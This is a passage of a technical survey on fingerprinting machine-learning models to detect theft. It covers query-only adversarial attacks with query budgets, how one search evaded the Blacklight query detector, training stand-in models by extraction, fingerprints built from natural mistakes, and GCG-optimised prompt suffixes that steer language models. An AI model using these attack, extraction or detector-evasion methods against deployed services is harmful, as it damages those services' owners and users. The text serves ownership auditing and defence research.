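Making a fingerprint from 100 images of 224×224 pixels, with five gradient steps for each, would take the auditor about 150 million queries. In 2018, one commercial image service charged at least \$2.40 per 1,000 queries, so the fingerprint would cost about \$360,000. Rounding is another problem, because if a service rounds its scores to a tenth of a percent, changing one pixel slightly will usually leave them unchanged, and the estimated derivative will be zero.

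### Random directions

Changing all the pixels at once is more efficient. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, draw $n$ patterns of random noise $u_1,\dots,u_n$, add each one to the image and subtract it, and weight the patterns by the resulting change in score. Applied to the loss, their estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i,$$

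where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. This takes $2n$ queries, whatever the size of the image.

The estimate is rough because it captures only the part of the gradient that lies along the $n$ sampled directions. For an image with $d$ values, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/d}$. With 50 directions, that is 0.13 for a 32×32 image and 0.018 for a 224×224 one. For the larger image, a short step along the estimate therefore lowers the loss only 1.8% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. But the estimate takes 100 queries, while measuring the full gradient takes 301,056, so the loss falls about 55 times as much per query.

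In a real network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so an exact measurement soon goes out of date. Many rough steps, each using few queries, therefore work better than one long step along an exactly measured gradient. If the loss were linear, the two approaches would work equally well. Ilyas and colleagues found that their method needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimating attacks.

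### Finding the boundary from labels alone

When the API returns only a label, small changes to an image usually have no visible effect, except at the decision boundary. Finding a boundary point is easy. The auditor takes a photograph that the source model labels "cat" and another that it labels "dog", blends them equally and asks for the label. If the answer is "cat", the boundary lies somewhere in the half nearer the dog, and the next query tests the middle of that half. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the distance between the photographs. (If a third class lies in between, the search finds the boundary with that class instead.)

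Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how to estimate a gradient direction from labels at such a point. In a later version of this idea, the search draws a line from the original photograph to the boundary and tilts it slightly in a random direction. A single query at the same distance along the tilted line reveals whether the boundary has come closer or moved away. Each answer gives only the sign of a change, but many signs add up to a direction. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, calculate that with $q$ perpendicular random directions the average squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

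$$\frac1d\Big(1+\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)\Big).$$

Exact measurements along the same directions would give $q/d$, so for large $q$, signs achieve about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 80%, of the cosine that exact measurements would. Most of the queries go into testing directions, because each direction takes one query and every step tests many directions. Finding the boundary again after a step takes only a short search like the one between the cat and the dog.

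### How many queries current searches need

Some of the most efficient searches do not estimate a gradient. Square Attack adds randomly placed coloured squares to an image and keeps those that increase the error. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) uses it as a benchmark. When the model returns only labels, the method in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a noise pattern based on the image's frequencies, then reverses blocks of it to bring the boundary closer. The table compares results for these methods with those of Ilyas and colleagues (2018), all on ImageNet classifiers.

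| Search | Answers used | Wrong label | Median queries | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | Any | 31 | 221 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | Any | 39 | 180 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Scores | Chosen | 11,550 | – |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Top label and its score | Chosen | 49,624 | – |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Labels | Chosen | 2.7 million | – |

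The averages for untargeted searches are much higher than the medians because a few images are very resistant. On the hardest 5% of images, Square Attack needed almost 2,800 queries on average.

Searches for a chosen label that use only the model's predicted labels have improved greatly since 2018. They usually start from a photograph of the chosen class and move it towards the original image while the model still gives it the chosen label. Xu, Cheng and colleagues tested such searches on an Inception-v4. With their best method, the image differed from the original by an average of about 29 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel after 2,000 queries, 8 after 10,000 and 4 after 20,000.

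*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) focuses on attacks that use fewer queries. Its method preserves the edges in the photograph of the target class and changes the smooth areas first. This reduced the distance to the original image by 60% in an average of 251 queries, compared with 845 for the next-best method.

An auditor could therefore make 100 untargeted examples from labels alone with about 18,000 queries, while 100 targeted examples with small changes would take about a million. However, these searches were designed to fool one model with few queries, and some of the methods they use to reduce queries may make worse fingerprints. For example, if a search starts from a photograph of a dog and the final image still has the dog's edges, independent models may also classify it as a dog. Many searches also reduce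 queries by trying only coarse, low-frequency patterns, but *Characteristic Examples* found that removing low frequencies made fingerprints more unique.

The source model's host may also notice the search. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that looks for large numbers of nearly identical images, which most searches produce. Liu, Zhang and colleagues evaded it completely by adding random noise to their queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that disturbs the scores, which would hinder an honest auditor as much as an attacker. An owner who wants the audit could switch off such defences, but could also run Generate for the auditor.

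### Training a stand-in for the source model

The alternative is to use queries to train a local copy of the source model, then make adversarial examples on the copy with ordinary gradient methods. This approach comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The attacker collects a small set of images, asks the target model to label them and trains a stand-in on the answers. The stand-in's gradients then suggest which images to ask about next:

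$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big),$$

where $O(x)$ is the label that the target model gave, $F_{O(x)}$ is the stand-in's score for that label, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The attacker labels the new images through the API, adds them to the training set and trains the stand-in again.

Each round doubles the number of images. Nine rounds starting with 100 images would take $100\times2^9=51{,}200$ queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits this growth by adding only a fixed number of randomly selected new images per round after the first few. Three rounds of doubling followed by six rounds of 400 new images each take $800+2{,}400=3{,}200$ queries.

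Kurakin and colleagues point out that a stand-in takes many queries to train, while direct search takes more queries for each example. If training the stand-in took 50,000 queries and direct search took 10,000 per image, the stand-in would use fewer queries overall for more than five images. Compared with an untargeted search that averages 180 queries per image, it would use fewer only for at least 278 images.

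Auditors can also combine the approaches. Xu, Cheng and colleagues add the gradients of local networks to the directions their search tests. For untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, using two such networks cut the average change after 2,000 queries from 23 brightness levels to 5. The networks helped much less with targeted attacks, and hardly at all by 20,000 queries. They were ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which are fine for an attack but risky for a fingerprint, because a direction that works on independent models is likely to produce false matches. It would be safer to use a stand-in trained on the source model's outputs.

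### Two transfers instead of one

An owner with the source model's weights needs an adversarial example to transfer only once, from the source model to the suspect model. An auditor who makes the example on a stand-in model needs it to transfer twice, first to the source model and then to the suspect model.

The auditor can check the transfer to the source model with one query per image. Suppose the stand-in labels 200 altered cats "dog", and the source model gives 120 of them the same label. The auditor keeps only those 120. A low success rate wastes some work but doesn't harm the fingerprint, because the source model labels every remaining image "dog". The auditor cannot check the transfer to the suspect model in advance, for the same reasons an owner cannot.

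An independent model can be more likely to match the stand-in on candidates that pass the check than on candidates in general. Suppose half of the candidates exploit weaknesses that nearly all networks share, and the source model and a typical independent model each agree with the stand-in on 90% of these. The other half depend on peculiarities of the source model that the stand-in copied imperfectly. The source model agrees on 30% of these, and the independent model on 10%. The independent model would therefore match on 50% of all candidates. The check removes most of the second group, which are the images that could distinguish a copy from a competitor. Three-quarters of the remaining images are then from the first group, and the independent model matches on 70% of what remains if the two models' answers are unrelated within each group.

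A stand-in has one advantage over direct search because it provides some evidence that an image will transfer to other derived models. The stand-in learned from the source model's answers, so it is itself an extracted copy, and every image that passes the check has the same label on both models. This evidence is weak because the auditor adjusted the image to suit that particular copy.

### Why an accurate boundary point may be useless

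An auditor can find a point on the source model's boundary using only queries. If the model labels one blend of two photographs "cat" and a very slightly different blend "dog", its boundary runs between them. A copy's boundary may not run through the same place. On the blends that Peng and colleagues made, for example, extracted copies tended to favour one class clearly.

*The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence from tamper detection, which uses inputs meant to change label when someone modifies a model. It compares five ways of making such inputs, using 270 models modified by fine-tuning the last layer, pruning, quantization or three kinds of malicious tampering. The table shows how much more often the inputs changed label than ordinary images did.

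| Method | Where it places inputs | Extra label changes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SDBF | Near steep boundaries | 42 |
| IBSF | Where several classes meet | 39 |
| PublicCheck | Where a generated image changes label | 22 |
| MiSentry | Where modified models disagree with the original | 14 |
| SSF | Where outputs are sensitive to the last layer's weights | 6 |

The three methods that search for boundaries produced the most fragile inputs, so an auditor making a fingerprint has to move each input some distance past the boundary, as IPGuard does.

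If the source model returns confidence scores, the auditor can read the margin directly. If it returns only labels, the auditor can instead use a measure from the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which adds random noise to an image many times and counts how often the model still gives the wanted label. If the source model labels 48 of 50 noisy versions "dog", the image is probably not right beside the boundary. Testing 100 images this way takes 5,000 queries. But an image that keeps its label under pixel noise may still lose it when the model's weights change, and independent models may also give it the same label.

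To find conferrable inputs, the auditor would have to test candidates on both independent and derived models. The auditor can download public networks to use as independent models, or train new ones on public data. Derived models are harder to get because fine-tuning or pruning the source model requires its weights, so the auditor can make only extracted copies. The auditor can train many of these on one set of the source model's recorded answers, but a large model may need more answers than the auditor can afford, and its host may block bulk queries as an attempt at distillation.

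Extracted copies might still be a useful guide, since they usually keep fewer of the source model's mistakes than fine-tuned or pruned copies do. An auditor who cannot make extracted copies can discard inputs on which independent models give the same answer as the source model, but cannot tell on which of the remaining inputs a thief's copy would give that answer.

### A scheme that only queries both models

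Few published schemes are designed for an auditor with query access alone. Godinot and colleagues compare ways of choosing inputs, including adversarial sampling, which uses the source model's gradients, and collecting photographs that the model misclassifies, which takes only queries. For language models, *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes ZeroPrint, which assumes API access to both the source and the suspect model and uses only the text they output. ZeroPrint estimates gradients, but it uses them as the fingerprint rather than to make adversarial examples.

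ZeroPrint starts with two requests to complete a piece of code and makes four variants of each by replacing words with similar ones. It sends every prompt to the model 20 times, for a total of 200 queries. Another network converts the prompts and answers into lists of 768 numbers, called embeddings, and ZeroPrint averages those of the repeated answers. For each original prompt, it then looks for a matrix $J$ such that

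$$\Delta y\approx J\,\Delta x,$$

where $\Delta x$ is the change in the prompt's embedding and $\Delta y$ the change in the answer's. The average of the two matrices is the model's fingerprint, and the correlation between two models' fingerprints measures their similarity.

Shao and colleagues justify this with a proof that, for a single artificial neuron and under simplifying approximations, the gradient carries more information about the weight than the output does. The practical estimate is much cruder than a true gradient, because four variants per prompt cannot determine the matrix's almost 590,000 entries. The calculation fills the gaps with a bias toward small values. In effect, ZeroPrint compares how two models' answers shift in response to the same eight rewordings.

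On 149 language models, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720. Three other methods that compare ordinary answers scored between 0.581 and 0.661. TRAP, which needs the source model's gradients to prepare its prompts, scored 0.712, so ZeroPrint did about as well without them. A method with access to both models' internals scored 0.896. At a false positive rate of 1%, ZeroPrint identified 37% of related pairs of models. Using 14 variants per prompt, which triples the number of queries to 600, raised its AUC to 0.778.

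## Ordinary inputs as an alternative to adversarial examples

Every imperfect classifier gets some ordinary photographs wrong, and these mistakes may identify it just as well as adversarial examples, which are photographs altered until the source model gets them wrong. Finding the ordinary mistakes takes labelled photographs and one query for each photograph. If the source model is 92% accurate, about 1,250 queries will turn up 100 mistakes. An auditor without gradients may need thousands of queries to make adversarial examples, and the label-only search of Liu, Zhang and colleagues needs about 18,000 to make 100.

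An unaltered photograph that the source model misclassifies also has no small perturbation for compression or a purifier to erase, and it looks like any other customer's query. A copy trained on the source model's answers should pick up many of the same mistakes, because the thief cannot easily tell which labels are wrong.

In *ModelDiff*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued against relying on ordinary inputs because these mostly test knowledge that unrelated models share. This is a good argument against using photographs that the source model labels correctly, but it is weaker against using those it mislabels, since there are many ways to be wrong and unrelated models are less likely to make the same mistake. Some mistakes are still common. For example, many networks will mislabel a blurred cat that looks like a dog. And if the dataset has the wrong label for a photograph, the model's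 apparent mistake is a correct answer that every good model will also give.

### Checking for the same mistakes

Godinot and colleagues built a deliberately simple baseline from this idea, the Anna Karenina Heuristic (AKH). It is named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike but unhappy ones differ. The owner picks a random photograph that the source model misclassifies, sends it to the suspect model, and flags the suspect if it gives the same wrong label. In practice, the owner sends many such photographs and counts the matches.

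AKH comes with a small guarantee. An exact copy always repeats the mistake, so the test always flags it. For a suspect model $S$ that differs from the source model $F$, let $a_S$ and $a_F$ be the two models' accuracies and $r$ the share of all photographs on which their labels differ. If $y$ is the correct label of a random photograph $x$, then

$$\Pr\big[S(x)\neq F(x)\;\big|\;F(x)\neq y\big]\;\ge\;\frac{r-(1-a_S)}{1-a_F}.$$

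The left-hand side is the chance that a single query clears the suspect.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 photographs, the source model gets 100 wrong, a competitor's model gets 80 wrong, and the two models disagree on 120. When they disagree on a photograph that the source model got right, the competitor's model must be wrong, so at most 80 of the disagreements are of this kind. The remaining disagreements, at least 40, are among the source model's 100 mistakes. Testing the competitor's model on one of those mistakes, picked at random, therefore has a probability of at least 0.4 of producing a disagreement and clearing the competitor of copying, compared with 0.12 for a random photograph.

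The bound is useless when the other model is weak. If that model were 85% accurate and still disagreed on 12% of photographs, the right-hand side would be negative.

More queries help only with a suitable decision rule. In the worst case of the example, the competitor's model repeats 60% of the source model's mistakes. The chance that it would repeat all of 20 randomly chosen mistakes is $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000, so an owner looking for an exact copy could safely require 20 matches out of 20. Godinot and colleagues suggest a majority vote, which reduces errors exponentially as the number of queries grows, but only if the competitor's model repeats fewer than half of the mistakes. At 60%, a majority vote with enough queries would almost always produce a false accusation.

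The guarantee also covers only exact copies. In the proof, a pruned or extracted copy counts as a different model, so the bound does not indicate how often AKH will detect one. For inexact copies, the owner has to set a threshold using known models, as with any other fingerprint.

### Comparing which photographs two models get right

*FBI* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) uses the whole pattern of successes and failures. When a service returns a single label, the method records only whether that label is correct. When a service lists its most likely labels, the method records the correct label's position in the list, or 0 if that label is missing.

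The method then calculates the mutual information between the two models' records, which measures how much one record reveals about the other. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of photographs for which the source model's record is $a$ and the suspect model's is $b$, the mutual information and the resulting distance are

$$I=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad D=1-\frac{I}{\min(H_F,H_S)},$$

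where $H_F$ and $H_S$ are the entropies of the two records, a measure of how varied each one is. The distance is 0 for identical records and 1 for statistically independent ones.

Suppose the owner sends 100 photographs, of which the source model gets 30 right and 70 wrong. A copy gets 26 of the 30 right and 66 of the 70 wrong, which gives a distance of 0.44. An independent model that gets half of each group right has a distance of 1, because the source model's results can't be used to predict the independent model's results.

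The choice of photographs matters a lot. Every model gets easy photographs right, which makes unrelated models look alike. On very hard ones, answers become so erratic that even a copy may differ from its source. Maho and colleagues got good results with a mix in which the source model gets 30% right and 70% wrong. Choosing the photographs on which a large collection of models disagrees most worked even better, but the owner needs such a collection.

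They tested the method on 35 ImageNet classifiers and 1,046 modified versions of them. Some modifications changed the weights, for example by pruning or fine-tuning. Others changed only how the service handled its inputs, for example by compressing each image or by randomized smoothing, which classifies several noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. The table gives the share of modified versions detected at a false positive rate of 5%, when services returned one label.

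| Test inputs | 100 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|
| IPGuard's adversarial examples | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Random photographs | 79.4% | 91.5% |
| 30% right, 70% wrong | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Photographs on which known models disagree most | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Even random photographs outperformed IPGuard. The methods did about equally well on pruned and low-precision copies, but randomized smoothing caused much more trouble for IPGuard, whose inputs sit close to a boundary that the added noise distorts. Maho and colleagues also report that no type of modification lowered their method's detection rate below 85%, but that claim cannot cover random photographs with 100 queries, which averaged 79.4%.

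The method needed 160 queries to reach a 95% detection rate when services returned one label per query, and 250 when they returned five. With five labels, it has to estimate 36 joint frequencies instead of four, so the same number of queries gives a less accurate estimate of each.

Maho and colleagues did not test extraction. They assume that the thief lacks the data, expertise or computing power to train a model from scratch. They also acknowledge that the method cannot handle a nearly perfect classifier. At 99.5% accuracy, an owner would need about 20,000 labelled photographs to find 100 mistakes.

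### Comparing which inputs a model treats alike

Matching labels one by one fails if the thief renames the classes or adapts the network to a new task. ModelDiff avoids this by pairing each photograph with an adversarial version and measuring how far each model's own output moves between the two. The resulting list of distances has the same length for any model, whatever its classes, and the cosine between two models' lists measures their similarity.

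SAC, the method introduced in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, drops the adversarial examples and compares all the inputs with one another. If $o_i$ is a model's list of confidence scores for input $i$, SAC calculates

$$C_{ij}=\frac{o_i\cdot o_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert\,\lVert o_j\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{distance}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\big|C^{S}_{ij}-C^{F}_{ij}\big|$$

for $n$ inputs, and flags the suspect model if the distance is small enough.

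Suppose the source model misclassifies a cat as a dog, with scores of 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for truck. It gives a real dog scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The cosine similarity between the two lists is 0.99, so the source model's outputs for the two animals are almost identical. Now suppose an independent model classifies the cat correctly, with scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and gives the dog the same scores as the source model does. The cosine similarity between its two lists is only 0.26.

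If the service returns only labels, SAC replaces each label with an artificial set of scores that gives most of the weight to that label and spreads the rest evenly. The cosine between two inputs' scores is then 1 if their labels match and a fixed lower value otherwise. The cosines therefore depend only on which inputs the model puts in the same class, so renaming the classes does not change them.

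SAC has two versions, which differ in their inputs. For SAC-w, the owner distils several copies of the source model and keeps the photographs that the source model and all the copies misclassify. The owner can also train independent models and keep only the mistakes that these models do not make. This amounts to selecting photographs that are already conferrable instead of altering photographs to make them so, and it also removes photographs that the dataset labels wrongly. SAC-m needs no extra models. It pastes patches of one photograph into another and sometimes flips the result, which makes the images hard enough that independent models disagree about them. On CIFAR-10, SAC-m took 4.45 seconds to prepare, SAC-w took 40 minutes, and conferrable adversarial examples took about seven hours.

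On CIFAR-10, SAC-w and SAC-m both had an AUC of 1.00 against copies trained only on the source model's labels, compared with 0.81 for IPGuard and 0.83 for conferrable examples. Against copies that had also gone through adversarial training, SAC-w still had an AUC of 1.00 and SAC-m had 0.92.

In a further experiment with a budget of 100 photographs, using only the source model's mistakes worked no better than using normal photographs. Both gave an AUC of 0.88 against label-trained copies. *Are You Stealing My Model?* attributes the poor result to a shortage of photographs. In that test, filtering the mistakes or making the inputs harder mattered more than whether the source model misclassified them.

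SAC also recognised CIFAR-10 networks that a thief had adapted to ten classes from CIFAR-100, with an AUC of 1.00 when the service returned scores. When the service returned only labels, the AUC was 0.9 if the thief had retrained just the last layer and 0.0 if every layer. An AUC of zero means every adapted copy looked less like the source model than every independent model did. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) applies the same kind of comparison to face recognition networks.

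### A common benchmark

Each of these methods did well in its developers' own tests, but those tests used different models and kinds of theft. To compare the methods fairly, Godinot and colleagues describe every fingerprint as a combination of three choices: which inputs to send (query sampling), what to record about the answers (representation), and how to compare the records (detection).

| Method | Query sampling | Representation | Detection |
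|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Adversarial examples near the boundary | Labels | Share that match |
| ModelDiff | Photographs and adversarial versions of them | Distance within each pair | Cosine similarity |
| AKH | Misclassified photographs | Labels | Share that match |
| FBI | Photographs, mostly misclassified | Right or wrong | Mutual information |
| SAC | Misclassified or spliced photographs | Similarity of every pair of outputs | Average difference |
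| MetaV | Images trained with the verifier | Scores | Trained network |

This allowed Godinot and colleagues to build about 100 new fingerprints by mixing the components of IPGuard, ModelDiff, SAC and ZestOfLIME. ZestOfLIME sends many variants of each photograph, with different patches altered in each.

They tested the methods on two existing collections of models. Li and colleagues built the first, ModelReuse, from two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2. They adapted each to recognise 102 kinds of flower or 120 breeds of dog, then pruned, quantized, distilled or extracted the adapted networks. The second, SACBench, consists of the CIFAR-10 models made for testing SAC. The table shows the percentage of copies that each method caught with 100 queries and a false positive rate of at most 5%.

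| How the thief made the copy | Collection | IPGuard | ModelDiff | Random photographs | ZestOfLIME | AKH | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left the weights unchanged | Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quantized | ModelReuse | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned | SACBench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Adapted to another dataset | SACBench | 100 | 100 | 48 | 78 | 100 | 100 |
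| Pruned | Both | 94 | 94 | 71 | 86 | 91 | 92 |
| Trained on the source's scores | Both | 64 | 59 | 46 | 74 | 78 | 81 |
| Trained on the source's labels | Both | 12 | 14 | 7 | 38 | 46 | 59 |
| Trained on labels, with adversarial training | SACBench | 2 | 16 | 6 | 29 | 92 | 100 |

Almost every method detected the copies that started from the source model's weights. Random photographs were enough to detect all the unchanged and fine-tuned copies, so a perfect score on those doesn't show that a fingerprint is good. Godinot and colleagues consider these cases solved and extraction the hard part of the problem.

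The methods differed most on copies trained on labels. IPGuard and ModelDiff did only slightly better than flagging models at random. AKH and SAC, which don't use adversarial examples, caught 46% and 59% of these copies.

Li and colleagues had already run into the same difficulty. ModelDiff gave the correct result for 132 of the 144 pairs of related models in ModelReuse. The 12 failures were apparently the collection's 12 extracted copies, since ModelDiff was reliable for every other kind of reuse.

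An extracted copy inherits the source model's peculiarities only through its answers, and labels reveal less of them than scores do.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Godinot and colleagues warn that the benchmarks are too easy. They measured how often the two models in each pair disagree on inputs that the source model misclassifies, which is the quantity in AKH's guarantee. In SACBench, this rate differs clearly between copies and independent models and varies little within each group, whereas in ModelReuse the two groups overlap heavily. They conclude that SACBench's models are especially well suited to SAC, which was developed alongside them. The same reasoning applies to AKH, since it measures the rate that separates SACBench's models so well.

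This probably explains why AKH did better in the table on label-trained copies that had also gone through adversarial training (92% caught) than on those that had not (46%). The extra training should make a copy harder to recognise, but the adversarially trained copies all came from SACBench, while the figure for the others also includes the harder models in ModelReuse.

However, a favourable benchmark does not fully explain AKH's results. AKH outperformed every existing method on the flower classifiers in ModelReuse and matched the best on the dog classifiers.

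A more serious limitation is that Godinot and colleagues tested only two of the many adversarial methods, IPGuard and ModelDiff, and neither selects inputs for transfer to extracted copies. Conferrable examples are selected for this. In the tests reported in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, they had an AUC of 1.00 against label-trained copies on Tiny-ImageNet, the same as SAC, but did worse than SAC on CIFAR-10. The benchmark therefore shows that natural mistakes detect extraction better than simple adversarial fingerprints do, but it is still open whether they also outperform more elaborate ones.

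The 100-query limit also affected some methods more than others. ZestOfLIME normally uses at least 1,000 queries, but SAC and ModelDiff got worse when the number of queries rose from 100 to 400. Godinot and colleagues suspect that with more inputs, the comparisons within each model become more alike for related and unrelated models, making the two groups harder to tell apart.

Natural mistakes can also improve adversarial search. When Godinot and colleagues started IPGuard's search from photographs that the source model already misclassified, IPGuard's detection rate on ModelReuse rose by about 10 percentage points. Such photographs may already lie in unusual parts of the model's decision regions, which would give the search a better starting point. Godinot and colleagues report this gain for ModelReuse as a whole, so it is unclear how much came from extracted copies.

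### Newer adversarial methods against AKH

The evaluations of AnaFP and IrisFP, two adversarial methods from 2026, include AKH for comparison. The table gives AUCs from Yang and colleagues' tests of AnaFP.

| Copies | AKH, CIFAR-10 | AnaFP, CIFAR-10 | AKH, CIFAR-100 | AnaFP, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.848 | 0.979 | 0.838 | 0.954 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.627 | 0.983 | 0.762 | 0.930 |
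| Distilled | 0.616 | 0.756 | 0.592 | 0.596 |
| Pruned, then distilled | 0.636 | 0.689 | 0.601 | 0.574 |
| All kinds | 0.723 | 0.957 | 0.802 | 0.893 |

AnaFP was clearly better at recognising copies that started from the source model's weights. AKH's score of 0.848 on fine-tuned copies casts doubt on the claim that fine-tuning is a solved problem. The long fine-tuning in these tests may have removed many of the source model's mistakes.

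Training on correct labels is an obvious way for a thief to remove natural mistakes, and it may explain AKH's poor results against adversarial training. The adversarially trained copies in SACBench learned from the source model's labels, which reinforced its mistakes, while Yang and colleagues presumably trained theirs on correct labels, which would have corrected those mistakes.

AKH may also have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Yang and colleagues describe it as using misclassified training photographs, whereas Godinot and colleagues suggest using the test set. The source model was trained for 600 passes, so it probably misclassifies very few of its training photographs, and many of those few may have incorrect labels.

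On distilled copies, AnaFP had a moderate lead on CIFAR-10 and almost none on CIFAR-100, where AKH was slightly better when the thief had pruned the network before distilling it. AKH took 20 seconds to prepare and AnaFP took 33 minutes.

Geng and colleagues compared IrisFP with a method they call AKH, but they describe it as making adversarial examples from misclassified photographs, which is closer to the improved IPGuard than to the original AKH baseline. IrisFP had the higher overall AUC in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture, for example 0.893 against 0.710 for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. But for a MobileNetV2 trained on the same data, their version of AKH was the best of the five methods at recognising distilled copies, with an AUC of 0.885.

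The tests of AnaFP and IrisFP did not include label-based extraction. Both groups trained their distilled copies on the source model's full confidence scores, which makes copies easier to detect. IPGuard's detection rate in the benchmark differed greatly between the two kinds of copy, so results for one don't reliably predict results for the other. Neither group compared its method with SAC or FBI. The results are therefore good evidence for using adversarial examples when the thief has the weights, but they don't show whether adversarial examples can match natural mistakes when the thief has only labels. Researchers could test this on the publicly available models in ModelReuse and SACBench.

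## Optimised prompts as fingerprints of language models

Most of the fingerprints described so far identify classifiers, which return one of a fixed set of labels. Models derived from a large language model still inherit some of its peculiar answers, but because its inputs and outputs are text, the owner cannot make tiny changes to an input or check whether two labels agree.

### What changes when the input is text

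A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released openly, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. To answer a prompt, the model computes a logit for every token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, point out that choosing the first token of the answer is a classification with one class per token, so language models have decision boundaries too. But a prompt cannot change gradually until it crosses a boundary, as an image can, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens.

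Answers are also harder to compare, since "North" and "The sun rises in the north" mean the same thing but share only one word. Most services pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. The service usually also adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text and wraps both in a template that marks who is speaking.

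*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much the system prompt can change a model's answer. When asked for a random string of four digits, Llama-2-13B-chat always returned 4529 with its default system prompt, but 8273 with a system prompt about marketing and 2341 with one about Shakespeare. Three other models returned 1234 every time, so a consistent answer doesn't necessarily identify a model.

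### Searching for a string

The owner chooses a harmless answer that other models are unlikely to give, such as a particular number or a false fact, and searches for a string of tokens that makes the source model give it. If the answer $t$ consists of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the search looks for the string $s$ that minimises

$$\mathcal L(s)=-\sum_{h\in H}\log P(t\mid h,s),\qquad P(t\mid h,s)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(t_i\mid h,s,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

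where $H$ is a set of templates or system prompts. Because the probabilities multiply, long answers are fragile. If fine-tuning leaves each token of a nine-token answer with a 90% chance of appearing, the whole answer appears only 39% of the time.

There are about $10^{144}$ strings of 32 tokens, so the search needs gradients to guide it. It represents each position as a list of 32,000 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the current token. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how the loss would change if another token were put there. Swapping a token is a large jump, which makes the estimate rough, so the search uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on the shortlisted strings and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This is the greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) method, and the fingerprints below all use it or a close variant. Making them therefore requires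 the source model's weights, unlike ZeroPrint, which only queries the model.

### TRAP and the exact model

A TRAP prompt asks for a random number and ends with a suffix, found by search, that makes the source model return a number its owner chose beforehand. Other models should return something else. Gubri and colleagues made 100 suffixes for each of three models, running the search for 1,500 steps, and collected ten answers to each suffix.

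| Digits in the number | Llama-2-7B-chat | Guanaco-7B | Vicuna-7B | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 100% | 96.0% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 100% | 97.0% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 76.8% | 96.0% | 75.5% | 0.001% |

These rates are for a single question, and an owner could ask many. The last false positive rate is the calculated chance of guessing five digits. The 1,000 answers from each of the nine other models are too few to measure a rate that low.

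Words, unlike pixels, have meanings, so an optimised suffix can hint at the target number. An unrestricted search produced a suffix for the number 4713 that contained "forty", "seven" and "XIII", and a different model, Guanaco-13B, consistently returned 4713 in response to it. Gubri and colleagues therefore banned digits and 445 related words, which lowered the false positive rate for Llama-2-7B-chat from 3.82% to 0.13%.

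The suffixes still worked after ordinary changes in sampling, at least 81% of the time at temperatures below 1, but they failed under some system prompts. They were also so specific that a suffix that worked on a 7-billion-parameter model never made the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same data give the chosen number.

TRAP was designed to test whether a service runs one exact model, and it is much worse at recognising that model's descendants. When Hu and colleagues tried it on variants of Llama-3-8B that other developers had trained further, it detected 59.6% of them and wrongly flagged 50% of unrelated models. The low detection rate is unsurprising given TRAP's purpose, but the false positive rate is hard to reconcile with the original 0.2%. The decision rule may be the cause. If almost every model scores near zero, the threshold will be near zero too, and a single answer that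 is right by chance is enough for a match.

### ProFLingo and false facts

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed *ProFLingo* to identify models derived from a given source model. Their fingerprint consists of 50 common-sense questions, each with a prefix that makes the source model give a chosen wrong answer. For example, the model answers "north" when asked where the sun rises. To keep the prefix from suggesting the answer, they built it only from pieces of words and banned the answer's keyword. They optimised each prefix for two templates at once, and people judged whether an answer had the intended meaning.

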